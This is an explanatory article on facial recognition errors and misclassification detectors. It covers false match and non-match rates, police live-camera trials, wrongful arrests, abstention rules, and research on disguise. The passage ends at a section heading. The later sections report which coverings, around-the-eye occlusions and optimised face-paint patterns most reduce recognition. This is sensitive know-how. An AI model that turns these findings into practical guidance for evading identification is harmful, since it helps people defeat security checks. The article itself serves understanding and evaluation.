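# Misclassification detection in facial recognition and other high-risk vision systems

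## How does a face recognition system decide, and what counts as a mistake?

Facial recognition automatically compares face images to determine whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and police use it to search collections of arrest photographs. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system in 1973. Deep neural networks took over the field in the 2010s, according to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025).

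Every vision system, including face recognition, is sometimes wrong. Misclassification detection means catching a wrong decision when the system makes it, before anyone acts on it. A separate function, the misclassification detector, takes the input and the decision and flags the decision if it is probably wrong. Much of the research on these detectors concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. A face recognition system works differently and can be wrong in more than one way.

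### From photograph to decision

At an automated passport gate, the camera's picture may contain several people, so a detection network finds the faces and picks out the traveller's, usually the largest and most central. An alignment step then locates the eyes, nose and mouth and shifts the image so that they sit in standard positions. Many current systems shrink the result to 112 by 112 pixels.

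Another network turns this small square into a face embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the face and is called a "template" when stored. Training adjusts the network so that two photographs of the same person give embeddings that are close together, whatever the lighting or expression, and photographs of different people give embeddings that are far apart. No single number in the list has an agreed meaning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests of commercial face recognition. In its 2021 round, templates ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*). Suppliers keep the contents of their templates secret.

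The gate does the same with the photograph stored in the passport and compares the two embeddings. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The operator sets a decision threshold in advance, say 0.4. The gate opens if the traveller's score is 0.62 and stays shut if it is 0.31. A score equal to the threshold counts as a match under NIST's testing rule.

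A high score is fairly direct evidence that the faces are alike, but a low score can come from two different people or from one person and a bad photograph. Grother and colleagues point out that developers do not build these algorithms to tell those two cases apart. A "no match" result therefore means only that the system did not find enough resemblance.

### One-to-one and one-to-many

The passport gate performs verification. The traveller claims an identity, and the system makes one comparison to check it. Two errors are possible:

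- A false match: two different people score at or above the threshold, and an impostor gets through. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that end this way.
- A false non-match: two images of one person score below the threshold, and the rightful holder is stuck at the gate. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that end this way.

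Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so an accuracy figure for a face system means little unless it gives both rates at the same threshold.

Identification, or one-to-many search, starts without a claimed identity. The system compares one face with every record in a database (the "gallery") and returns the records that score highest. Error rates are calculated per search instead of per comparison. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that don't return the person's record because it scored below the threshold or ranked too low on the list.

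The size of the gallery makes a large difference to false positives. Most algorithms run a search as N separate comparisons, one for each person enrolled, and for these NIST gives the formula

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is roughly N × FMR when the FMR is very small. Suppose the FMR is one in a million, which sounds excellent. On a watchlist of 10,000 people, about 1% of innocent passers-by would set off an alert. In a gallery of 12 million, practically every search would return a stranger. Grother and colleagues ran the sum in the other direction for their own 12-million-person test: holding false positives to one search in 400 required an FMR of about one in 5 billion. A significant minority of algorithms do not work as N independent comparisons, and for those only an actual search trial gives the rate.

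A large search needs a strict threshold, which causes misses even when the algorithm ranks the right person first. This happened in thousands of NIST's mugshot searches, where the correct record topped the list but scored too low to count. With 12 million people enrolled, the best algorithms of 2021 failed to rank the right person first in about one search in a thousand. When testers allowed a false positive in only one in a thousand searches for people who weren't enrolled, the two most accurate algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people they should have found. The scores of genuine pairs and wrong pairs overlap because ageing and poor images lower the scores of genuine pairs, while twins and lookalikes raise the scores of wrong pairs. The 2021 percentages are five years old, but any system whose scores overlap has the same problem.

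### Who makes the decision

Agencies use search in three ways that differ in how much they leave to the machine. Grother and colleagues set them side by side:

| | Positive identification | Watchlist search | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Entry to a gym or cruise ship | Spotting a deported person at a border | A photograph from a crime scene |
| Threshold | High | High | Zero |
| Usual correct result | One name | An empty list | A list of set length with the right person near the top |
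| Human review | Rare, after a rejection | Rare, after an alert | Always |

In the two uses with a high threshold, the software's output is nearly the final decision, and staff review only the exceptions. The number of exceptions they can review often determines the threshold. In one of NIST's examples, a passport office handles 10,000 applications a day and has staff to review ten cases an hour. It might aim for an FPIR of 0.024, which comes to 240 false positives a day, or ten an hour around the clock.

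An investigative search has no effective threshold. The software returns the 20 or 50 closest faces even if the person in the photograph is not in the database, so its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is always 100%. This is harmless in itself because the list is only a set of leads and a human examiner makes the identification, but it becomes dangerous if somebody treats the top candidate as a match. A misclassification detector also has less to work on, because the software has not identified anyone. The most useful warning would be that the right person is probably not on the list.

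An algorithm may fail before it computes a score, because it finds no face in the image or cannot make a template from it. NIST's testers count this as a miss when the person is enrolled. That is fair at a passport gate, where the traveller wants to be recognised, but risky for a watchlist, because a wanted person may spoil the image on purpose. Grother and colleagues advise agencies to investigate such a failure as though the search had raised an alert.

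Test databases can contain errors, so a very low measured error rate partly reflects the quality of the database. NIST staff inspected 600 pairs of photographs that leading algorithms had failed to match. About 15% clearly showed two different people under one label, and about 30% included a picture of a tattoo of a face. The staff estimated that these errors alone kept the measured miss rate from falling below about 0.18%. Among the false positives, they found T-shirts printed with Bob Marley and Che Guevara.

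### How an ordinary classifier differs

An image classifier has a fixed set of classes. A standard teaching example reads handwritten digits, and its ten classes are the digits 0 to 9. For each image the network computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into values that add up to one:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. That probability, here 0.87, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe MSP as the standard baseline for predicting which decisions are wrong. The system accepts a decision if its MSP reaches a set threshold. Otherwise it abstains, which can mean passing the case to a person.

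Face networks often start out as classifiers too. In training, each person in the dataset is a class, and the largest public dataset that Kim and colleagues list has 2 million people and 42 million images. The common training methods scale every embedding to the same length, so that only its direction matters, and add a penalty called a margin. In the widely used ArcFace, the logit for the correct person is s · cos(θ + m) instead of s · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the photograph's embedding and that person's reference direction, s is a scaling constant and m is the margin. The margin makes the correct answer harder to reach, so training has to pull photographs of one person into a tighter cluster than plain softmax would.

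After training, developers discard the classes. Travellers at a passport gate are generally not in the training set, so probabilities over the 2 million training identities would be useless. The system keeps the embedding and the similarity score, but a similarity of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that two faces belong to the same person. Some algorithms report scores that are not cosines, such as the top score of 3.142 in NIST's sample candidate list.

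A digit classifier shown a photograph of a cat still outputs a digit, because its ten softmax values must add up to one. But a watchlist search can return no match, which is usually the correct result. Methods that use softmax outputs to detect likely errors therefore do not carry over directly to face recognition, which needs some other sign that a particular decision is doubtful.

### What a misclassification detector is

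Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues, in *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, give a compact definition. Let x be an input and ŷ the model's decision on it. A misclassification detector is a function

D(x, ŷ) → {0, 1}

where 1 means that the decision is probably wrong and 0 that it is probably right. When D outputs 1, it flags the decision. The function matters only in use, when nobody yet knows the true answer; in a laboratory test the answer key already shows which decisions were wrong. Most detectors first compute a confidence score and then flag everything below a cut-off, and the ways of computing that score are a subject of their own.

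For a face recognition system, the input x is the new image together with the stored image or gallery, and the output ŷ is "same person", "different people", a name from a watchlist, or an empty list. If the detector flags a name as a possible error, an officer can compare the two photographs. Flagging an empty list is much harder, because the detector would have to pick out a person who should have triggered an alert from among thousands of passers-by for whom the empty list was correct.

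The detector is itself a classifier with two possible answers, and it makes two kinds of error. It can miss a mistake, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a correct decision. (A false alert on a watchlist is different, because it is an error by the face system.) Good systems are seldom wrong, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than caught mistakes. If 1,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, a detector that catches 95% of the mistakes and flags 5% of the correct decisions will catch 950 mistakes and miss 50. It will also flag 4,950 correct decisions, so only about one flag in six will mark a real mistake.

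For this reason, Johnsen and colleagues object to evaluations that fix the share of mistakes caught, say at 95%, and then report only the share of correct decisions flagged. Staff care about how many of the flags are real mistakes. Accuracy is no better, because in the example above a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Johnsen and colleagues recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient instead, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for such a detector.

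### Three checks that are easy to confuse with it

Suppose the identical twin of a wanted man walks past a watchlist camera. Twins often score above even strict thresholds, so the system wrongly raises an alert. The picture is sharp, the face is ordinary, and the twin isn't trying to deceive the system, so only a misclassification detector is meant to catch the error.

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training images, such as a cartoon face or a picture from a faulty camera. The twin's photograph would pass this check. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scores and thresholds for detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting misclassifications. The system first decides whether the input is familiar, and only then whether to trust the answer. Unfamiliar images tend to produce more errors, but a system can still classify some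 of them correctly and make mistakes on familiar images.

Presentation attack detection checks whether somebody is trying to interfere with the system through what they show the camera, such as a printed photograph or a silicone mask. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) separates attempts to pass as another person, as in bank fraud, from attempts to avoid being recognised, as when a barred gambler enters a casino. The detector judges what the camera is shown, regardless of the match result. The test counts an ordinary protective face mask as one type of attack, so a detector could rightly report the mask on a traveller whom the system had identified correctly.

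A confidence score is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that decisions given 90% confidence turn out right nine times in ten. Calibration is useful for planning, but it does not by itself identify mistakes. A system that is right 97% of the time could assign 97% confidence to every decision. It would be perfectly calibrated overall, but nobody could tell from the scores which 3% of decisions were wrong.

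## Why is high accuracy not enough?

Face recognition has improved a great deal since NIST's 2021 tests, when the two best algorithms missed 3% to 5% of the people they should have found in a gallery of 12 million, with a limit of one false positive per 1,000 searches. *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale*, a trade press report from Biometric Update, gives a miss rate of 1.11% for the latest algorithm from the French supplier Idemia, at the same gallery size and false positive limit.

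Facial recognition algorithms miss fewer people when the gallery is smaller. Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* gives a median miss rate of 0.61% with 640,000 people enrolled and 10.34% with 12 million. An algorithm from a newcomer, TrueSight Laboratories, did much better in the results NIST released on 4 September 2026, missing 0.05% of enrolled people, or one in 2,000, in a gallery of 1.6 million.

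The kind of photograph matters at least as much as the size of the gallery. NIST usually sets the threshold so that three searches in 1,000 give a false positive. These are the Idemia algorithm's miss rates for different pairs of photographs:

| Photographs compared | Enrolled people missed |
|---|---|
| Mugshot and mugshot | 0.05% |
| Visa photo and border photo | 0.13% |
| Webcam photo and mugshot | 0.55% |
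| Border photo and border photo | 1.21% |
| Visa photo and kiosk photo | 4.74% |
| Profile view and mugshot | 7.50% |

One algorithm's worst rate is 150 times its best in one test programme. These may be the last figures in their series. According to Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition identification tests reopen with new entry rules*, NIST stopped taking entries on 30 October and planned to reopen the test a month later with new datasets.

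In a June talk on whether face recognition is a solved problem, Patrick Grother of NIST said that a search will succeed every time under certain conditions (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*). The algorithm must be recent and among the leaders, and the person must be in the database. The stored photograph must not be too old, and the image must be unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. Even then, he listed exceptions, including twins and partly covered faces.

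He also put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and ran ten algorithms on other pictures of his face. A 2014 photograph in full profile still brought up his record first, with a high score. Another photograph failed to bring up his record among the top 50. Very poor images can cause false positives as well as misses. In one of his examples, a face only 32 by 24 pixels got a high score against a picture of someone else.

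### Alerts on the street

Police who scan faces from a van in a shopping street control few of these conditions. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* page reports the results of a trial that ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026. In 100 deployments, cameras on or near a marked police vehicle scanned 1,380,882 faces and compared them with a list of people the police were looking for. The system raised 292 alerts, of which 9 were wrong, and officers made 122 arrests.

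The force reports an error rate of 0.00065%, which is its 9 wrong alerts divided by all the faces scanned. That rate is reassuring for a passer-by, because only about one face in 153,000 set off a wrong alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that were wrong, which was 3.1%, or about one in 32.

The share of wrong alerts also depends on the crowd. Anybody who walks past can cause a wrong alert, but only people on the list can cause a correct one. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts. If the trial's average rate of wrong alerts per face applied there, one or two of the 15 were wrong, or about one in ten. The software would have been no worse than elsewhere in the state, but fewer of the people scanned would have been wanted.

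Neither percentage counts the wanted people who walked past without an alert. The system pixelated every face that did not match and deleted its data at once, which protects the public's privacy but leaves nothing to check afterwards. Even with a full recording, counting the people it missed would require identifying more than a million strangers.

The system could miss many people without this showing up in the published results. The cameras correctly picked out 283 people. If the system missed 1% of the listed people who passed, it missed about 3. If it missed 30%, it missed about 121. The rate of wrong alerts would be 0.00065% in both cases. The force says it sets a conservative threshold to keep wrong alerts down, but a stricter threshold means more misses. To measure the misses, testers would have to put volunteers on the list and send them past the cameras. Tests with volunteers who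 walk normally would still reveal little about how often the system misses people who disguise themselves to avoid the cameras.

British figures have the same gap. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, reports that the Metropolitan Police's live cameras raised 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were right, and that the alerts led to 962 arrests. The ten wrong alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts and 0.0003% of the faces scanned. The Metropolitan Police statement *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* gives a similar count for "last year": 12 false alerts from more than three million faces.

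These results imply a very strict threshold. The watchlist holds about 17,000 people, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. Ten wrong alerts in three million searches of a list that size give a false match rate of about one in 5 billion, if the software compares each face with each record independently. That is about as strict as the setting in NIST's 12-million-person test. London's cameras therefore run at a setting that causes misses even with good photographs, whereas they film people walking down a street.

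A system can also make few errors and still bring no benefit. The British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, and Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. That is a lower rate of false matches per face scanned than Western Australia's, but a camera that was switched off would have made no false matches.

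Greater Manchester Police publishes the results of each deployment in its *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). On 12 December 2025, its city-centre cameras detected 40,766 faces, and the system compared them with a watchlist of 9,233 people and raised 15 alerts. Officers confirmed 13 as true, and the other two are listed as true but unconfirmed. The register has columns for alerts, false alerts, arrests and faces seen, but none for people the system missed, because that number is unknown.

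### When a wrong match leads to an arrest

US police have arrested people based on investigative searches, which always return a list of candidates. By June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, knew of 15 people whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes two of them. The ACLU represents one of the two, so much of the account is his side of a lawsuit.

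In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Dillon says he had never been to the town. A sheriff's office employee had run grainy surveillance pictures through a face search, which returned Dillon as a possible match. A restaurant worker then picked his photograph out of a line-up. According to a lawsuit over the arrest, the police did not tell the court that another worker had called the suspect a regular customer, or that a search of number-plate cameras had found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant. Dillon spent a night in jail, and the prosecutor later dropped the charges.

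The line-up was not independent evidence, because the software had picked Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the pictures. He was therefore likely to look more like that man than the randomly chosen people beside him did, which made the witness more likely to repeat the software's mistake.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested a man from North Carolina after a wrong facial recognition result. He spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* describes the case of a Ms Williams, who lost her job because of her arrest and still worries, five years later, that it could happen again.

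Police forces reply that officers decide what to do, not the software. In Western Australia, officers check every alert, and an alert alone is not grounds for arrest. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Metropolitan Police's work on live facial recognition, told The Straits Times that there had "never been an arrest on the back of a false alert". This is a good answer for live cameras, because an officer can often clear up a wrong alert by talking to the person on the street. It is much weaker for investigative searches, where the person may be hundreds of miles away and know nothing about the search until the police arrive with a warrant.

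A false alert can do harm even without an arrest. One of the people who unsuccessfully challenged London's cameras in court was a community worker whom the system had wrongly identified. Eight of the ten false alerts in the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 report involved Black people, according to BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are too few to show whether the imbalance is due to chance.

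The arrest cases show that somebody can lose three months of their life to a false match, but they do not show how often this happens. The 15 people are only those whose cases became public, and there may be others whose arrests nobody traced back to a face search. There is also no reliable count of searches to divide by. POST does give one for England and Wales, where police used face search on recorded images 252,798 times in 2024, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many of those searches sent officers after the wrong person.

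### Giving no answer instead of a wrong one

Safety engineers distinguish between a component that gives a wrong output and one that gives no output. A missing output is usually easier to deal with, because the rest of the system can detect it and switch to a backup. A wrong output looks just like a right one, so the system acts on it.

A fail-omission classifier gives either an answer that the system can rely on or no answer. In practice, engineers add a misclassification detector after an ordinary classifier, and the system abstains whenever the detector flags a decision.

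Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides by itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. In the previous section's example, the system gets 1,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong, and the detector flags 950 of those errors along with 4,950 correct decisions. The system leaves these 5,900 cases for someone else to handle and decides the other 94,100, so its coverage is 94.1%. Only 50 of those 94,100 decisions are wrong, so its selective risk is 50 / 94,100, or about 0.05%, compared with 1% without the detector.

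Coverage and selective risk have to be considered together. A system that always abstained would never give a wrong answer, but its coverage would be zero. With no detector, coverage is 100% and selective risk is the ordinary error rate. Most useful choices lie between these extremes, and moving the detector's cut-off trades coverage against selective risk.

An omission is safe only if a person or another system notices it and takes over. This is easy at a passport gate, since the gate stays shut and the traveller goes to a desk. It is harder with a watchlist camera, because if the system drops a doubtful face without reporting it, the operator sees the same empty list as for someone who is not on the watchlist. To work as a fail-omission system, the camera needs a third output, "could not decide", and somebody has to respond to it.

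### When is a second look worth the cost?

An operator still has to decide how doubtful a case must be before the system abstains. The standard answer is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1957 in work on machines that read printed characters.

Let p be the probability that a decision is correct. Let W be the cost of acting on a wrong decision and R the cost of referring the case for a second look. If the system acts on its decision, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it refers the case, the cost is R. Referring is cheaper when

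(1 − p) × W > R

which rearranges to

p < 1 − R / W

Suppose a wrong decision costs 100 and a second look costs 2. Then the system should refer every case in which p, the probability that its decision is correct, is below 1 − 2/100 = 0.98. Acting without a second look costs 5 on average at p = 0.95, so the second look is worthwhile, but only 1 at p = 0.99, so it isn't. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the operator can decide how many second looks one wrongful stop is worth without pricing either in pounds.

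This version assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong with probability q, the expected loss from a referral is R + q × W, and the cut-off in the example falls to 0.98 − q. If the reviewer is wrong in 3% of cases, the system should refer only cases below 0.95. If the reviewer is wrong often enough, no case is worth referring.

In face recognition, false matches and false non-matches usually do different amounts of harm, so the rule gives a separate cut-off for each. Let m be the probability that two photographs show the same person. Suppose that at the door of a secure building the loss is 100 for a false match, 10 for a false non-match and 2 for a second look by a guard. The door should open automatically if m is above 0.98, because the expected loss from opening it, (1 − m) × 100, is then less than 2. It should stay shut if m is below 0.2, because the expected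 loss from keeping it shut, m × 10, is then less than 2. A guard should check everything in between.

The same calculation shows why nobody reviews the faces that pass a watchlist camera without an alert. Suppose the Western Australian system did miss 30% of listed people, so that 121 of them were among the 1.38 million faces without an alert. About one in 11,400 of those faces would then belong to a missed person. Reviewing them all would make sense only if finding one missed person justified checking about 11,400 faces. That might be true for a terrorist on the way to an attack, but it can't be true for most people on a police list. Reviewing for missed people becomes practical only if something can first pick out a small group of doubtful faces.

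Alerts are much easier to handle because there are so few. In Western Australia, 96.9% of alerts were right. That is below the 98% threshold above, so an officer should check each one, as officers did. In London, 99.5% were right, so the rule would let officers act without checking. They check anyway, which makes sense if they think one wrongful stop is worse than about 208 quick looks at a screen.

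Those percentages are averages over all alerts, but the rule requires a probability for the particular case, and that probability must be calibrated. Suppose a system reports 0.99 for a group of decisions of which only 90% are right. An operator following the rule acts on all of them without a second look, expecting an average cost of 1 per case. The real average is 10, five times the cost of a second look.

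Face recognition software supplies only a similarity score, which is not a probability. Each developer chooses its own scale, which may run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). Grother's talk compares the scores that two algorithms gave to a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave them 0.41, a strong match on its scale because fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the same pair 0.56 but failed to match them.

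An operator could estimate the probability that an alert is right by counting how often past alerts with the same score were right, but ten wrong alerts a year are very few to learn from. The probability for a given score would also change with the camera, the watchlist and the crowd, and it could differ between groups of people. For one algorithm, NIST found about 200 times as many false positives per search for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women, which accounts for a small part of the difference. If both groups were equally likely to be on a watchlist, the same score from that algorithm would be much weaker evidence against an East Asian woman. An operator who converted scores to probabilities the same way for everyone would give too few alerts about East Asian women a second look.

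## What does deliberate disguise do to face recognition?

Nearly all the error rates so far come from people who were not trying to fool a camera, but some of the people the police most want to find will try. In evasion disguise, a person tries not to look like themselves, as a fugitive might when walking past a watchlist camera, and success produces a false non-match. In impersonation disguise, a person tries to look like one particular other person, as someone travelling on a stolen passport might, and success produces a false match.

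For decades, psychologists studied disguise mostly by photographing people with and without a wig, a false beard or glasses. Noyes and Jenkins (2019), in *Deliberate disguise in face identification*, objected that these experiments fixed the disguise in advance, whereas real people choose whatever they think will work on their own face. The earlier experiments also ignored impersonation.

### Twenty-six volunteers against a network

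Noyes and Jenkins built the FAÇADE image set with 26 volunteers, 13 women and 13 men, mostly young researchers around the psychology department at the University of York. Each volunteer already had a work profile photograph, taken six months to four years earlier. For the evasion picture, volunteers had to look unlike their own profile photograph. For the two impersonation pictures, they had to look like someone else's photograph. In one, the target already resembled them, and in the other, the target was a random person of the same sex.

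The experimenters set the goals and let the volunteers choose their methods. They supplied the props and make-up that people asked for, gave them time to prepare, and offered £50 for the best disguise of each kind. The result had to look like an ordinary face, not fancy dress, and nobody could wear anything that a passport check would make them take off, such as a hat, scarf or mask. This last rule matters for security because it excludes disguises that a guard could defeat by asking the person to remove them.

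Each volunteer appears in six pairs of photographs, which makes 156 pairs. In three of the six, an undisguised photograph of the volunteer is paired with their own profile photograph, a lookalike's or a random person's. The other three repeat these pairings with the volunteer in disguise.

Noyes, Parde and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing through disguise*, ran a face recognition network from 2016 on all 156 pairs. They set the decision threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.46, which one in 1,000 pairs of different people reached in a separate set of everyday photographs.

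The network made no mistakes on the undisguised pairs or the impersonation pairs, even when the impersonator already looked like the target before the disguise. On the evasion pairs its accuracy fell to chance, about half, or roughly 13 of the 26 volunteers. The network wasn't guessing, since at the same threshold it had matched every one of these people when they were undisguised. Every error was a failure to match a volunteer with their own profile photograph.

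With so few faces, thirteen misses in 26 pairs are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Finding no errors in 52 impersonation pairs is compatible with a true error rate as high as about 6%, which would mean many errors at a busy border. But the gap between the two kinds of disguise is much too wide to be due to chance. People who didn't know the volunteers also found evasion harder to see through than impersonation.

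Evasion is easier than impersonation because a person only has to look different enough from their own stored photograph, and it doesn't matter how. To impersonate someone, they have to look enough like one particular face, and a disguise doesn't change their bone structure.

The 2016 network is now outdated. It was trained on about half a million images of some 10,000 people, roughly 1% as many images as the largest public set has today. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the FAÇADE test on a newer network. Judging by how much newer systems have improved on other altered faces, a current system would probably miss fewer than half of the evaders, but how many fewer is a guess.

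### Celebrities and their lookalikes

*Recognizing Disguised Faces in the Wild* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a larger benchmark, with 11,157 images of 1,000 people, most of them celebrities whose pictures came from the internet. Each person has a plain frontal photograph and at least one disguised one, and 874 also have pictures of impersonators. The benchmark counts hats, veils, glasses, beards and make-up as disguises, whether or not the wearer meant to hide, and its impersonators include people who just happen to look like a celebrity.

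The benchmark has three protocols, each made up of pairs that a system must accept or reject:

- **Impersonation.** The system should accept two plain photographs of one person and reject pictures of that person's impersonators.
- **Obfuscation**, which is roughly evasion. The system should accept a person's disguised photographs as theirs and reject photographs of other people in the set.
- **Overall**, which pools the pairs from both.

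Twelve teams entered a competition on it. The best entry on each protocol accepted these shares of the same-person pairs:

| Protocol | False matches held to 1 in 100 | False matches held to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 96.80% | 57.64% |
| Obfuscation | 90.65% | 80.56% |
| Overall | 90.62% | 79.26% |

The 57.64% at the stricter setting is the share of same-person pairs that the best entry accepted in the impersonation protocol. These pairs are all plain photographs with no disguise, and the entry accepted 343 of the 595 and rejected the other 252. The figure therefore doesn't contradict FAÇADE, although it makes impersonation look like the harder problem.

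The system rejected honest users because of how the test sets the threshold. All the different-person pairs in this protocol involve lookalikes, so the threshold must be high enough that only one lookalike in 1,000 gets through. This is far stricter than letting through one stranger in 1,000, and many ordinary photographs score below the threshold. Noyes and colleagues set their threshold on ordinary strangers, as an operator normally would. FAÇADE therefore estimates how often a disguise beats a normally configured system, while the 2018 figure estimates how often honest users would be rejected if the threshold were set to keep lookalikes out.

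Singh and colleagues also looked at the same-person pairs that the competition's best three entries failed to match. In most of these pairs, something covered the area around the eyes. A change of hair caused little trouble when the face was unchanged.

A second competition in 2019 added plastic surgery and bridal make-up. Impersonators were the hardest group in both years. Singh, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias*, report that the 2019 entries accepted fewer than 10% of same-person pairs when the rules allowed no false matches. Under that rule, a single extreme lookalike or mislabelled photograph can set the threshold, so the 10% figure is not a forecast for a working system. The entries were not outdated, though, as one used ArcFace, the margin-based training method. Deng and Zafeiriou, in *ArcFace for disguised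 face recognition*, describe its results as the state of the art on that challenge.

### How newer systems cope

Photographs of celebrities differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether the sunglasses or the bad lighting caused a miss. In *CounterFace*, Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using image generators to make artificial faces and then change one thing about each, such as adding a scarf. Automatic checks removed pairs of images in which anything else had changed. That left 11,821 pairs covering 20 kinds of change and eight groups of people.

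They tested two commercial systems, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++, and four open ones, with each threshold set for one false match in 1,000. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that four of the six systems missed, as a simple average over the eight groups:

| Change | FaceNet (2015) | MagFace (2021) | AdaFace (2022) | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face mask | 66.4% | 46.7% | 24.8% | 10.5% |
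| Sunglasses | 52.5% | 24.2% | 19.1% | 8.5% |
| Bald head | 58.7% | 8.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Heavy make-up | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Scarf | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Changes to hair, make-up or anything at the edge of the face have almost no effect on newer systems. Covering part of the face still reduces their accuracy, though much less than it reduced FaceNet's. Changes that training photographs rarely show, such as facial hair on women, also caused many misses.

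The averages hide large differences between groups. Rekognition missed 24% of East Asian men and 29% of East Asian women in sunglasses, and at most 4% of any other group. AdaFace recognised about four in five people in sunglasses. The paper's figures don't support the university's own news page, University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Keep the beard* (2026), which describes almost all the systems other than Amazon's as unable to recognise people in sunglasses at all.

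These figures warrant some caution. Each combination of a change and a group has at most 75 pairs, so a rate of 2.67% is two pairs out of 75. For 95% of the 1,583 pairs in a survey, most respondents agreed that both pictures showed the same person. The generator may have altered the identity in a few of the rest, and a "miss" there would be correct. Nobody in this test was trying to evade recognition, whereas the FAÇADE volunteers could change several things together and check the effect in a mirror.

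*OODFace* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 open models and three Chinese commercial services on real photographs with simulated changes. It measured accuracy at deciding whether two photographs show the same person, where guessing would score about 50%. AdaFace's accuracy fell from 99.83% to 99.70% with simulated make-up, 99.31% with a fringe and glasses, and 98.43% with blocks pasted over parts of the face. The blocks lowered the older FaceNet's accuracy from 99.23% to 93.74%.

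The three commercial services behaved differently, refusing between 30% and 40% of the images with pasted blocks because they could not find a face. On the images they accepted, two of the services were right about 98% of the time or more, and iFLYTEK's was right 87% of the time. A refusal is not a misidentification, so an operator who follows up refusals could still catch somebody who hides that much of their face. In winter, though, when many people cover their faces outdoors, there would be a great many refusals to follow up.

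The most recent physical test concerns paint. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, with money from the Luxembourg Army, had a computer search for patterns that lower a network's similarity scores. Helpers then painted these on the faces of 20 volunteers. The team took 1,120 photographs and ran them through ten open models:

| Face | Average accuracy of the ten models |
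|---|---|
| Unpainted | 99.5% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% |
| Optimised pattern, limited colours | 82.8% |
| Optimised pattern, any colours | 80.2% |

Results again varied widely between models. With the strongest pattern, one FaceNet model fell to 48.7%, but all three models built on transformers, a newer network design, stayed above 90%. The same pattern had cut the average to 26% in a computer simulation, so it had far less effect when painted on real faces. The paint lowered nearly everyone's scores, but often not below the threshold.

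The test conditions made it harder for the paint to defeat recognition, because all of a volunteer's photographs were taken on one day, in good and constant light, and the thresholds were tuned to that session. Several volunteers could not unlock their own phones while painted. Borsukiewicz and colleagues think that phone makers use a stricter threshold, so even a modest drop in score would lead to a rejection.

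Most of the results in this section, including those from FAÇADE, the 2018 competition and CounterFace, are miss rates at a threshold that lets through one false match in 1,000. The London cameras appear to run at about one in 5 billion, which is five million times stricter. A face that only just clears the laboratory threshold would fail there, so the same disguise would cause more misses on a London street than in these tests. The newest commercial systems should miss fewer disguised faces, since they are better than anything on the list above except perhaps Rekognition. There is no public test of a current commercial system, at a watchlist threshold, on people who chose their own disguises. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say what share of determined evaders a watchlist camera would catch.

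### A good evasion looks like a stranger

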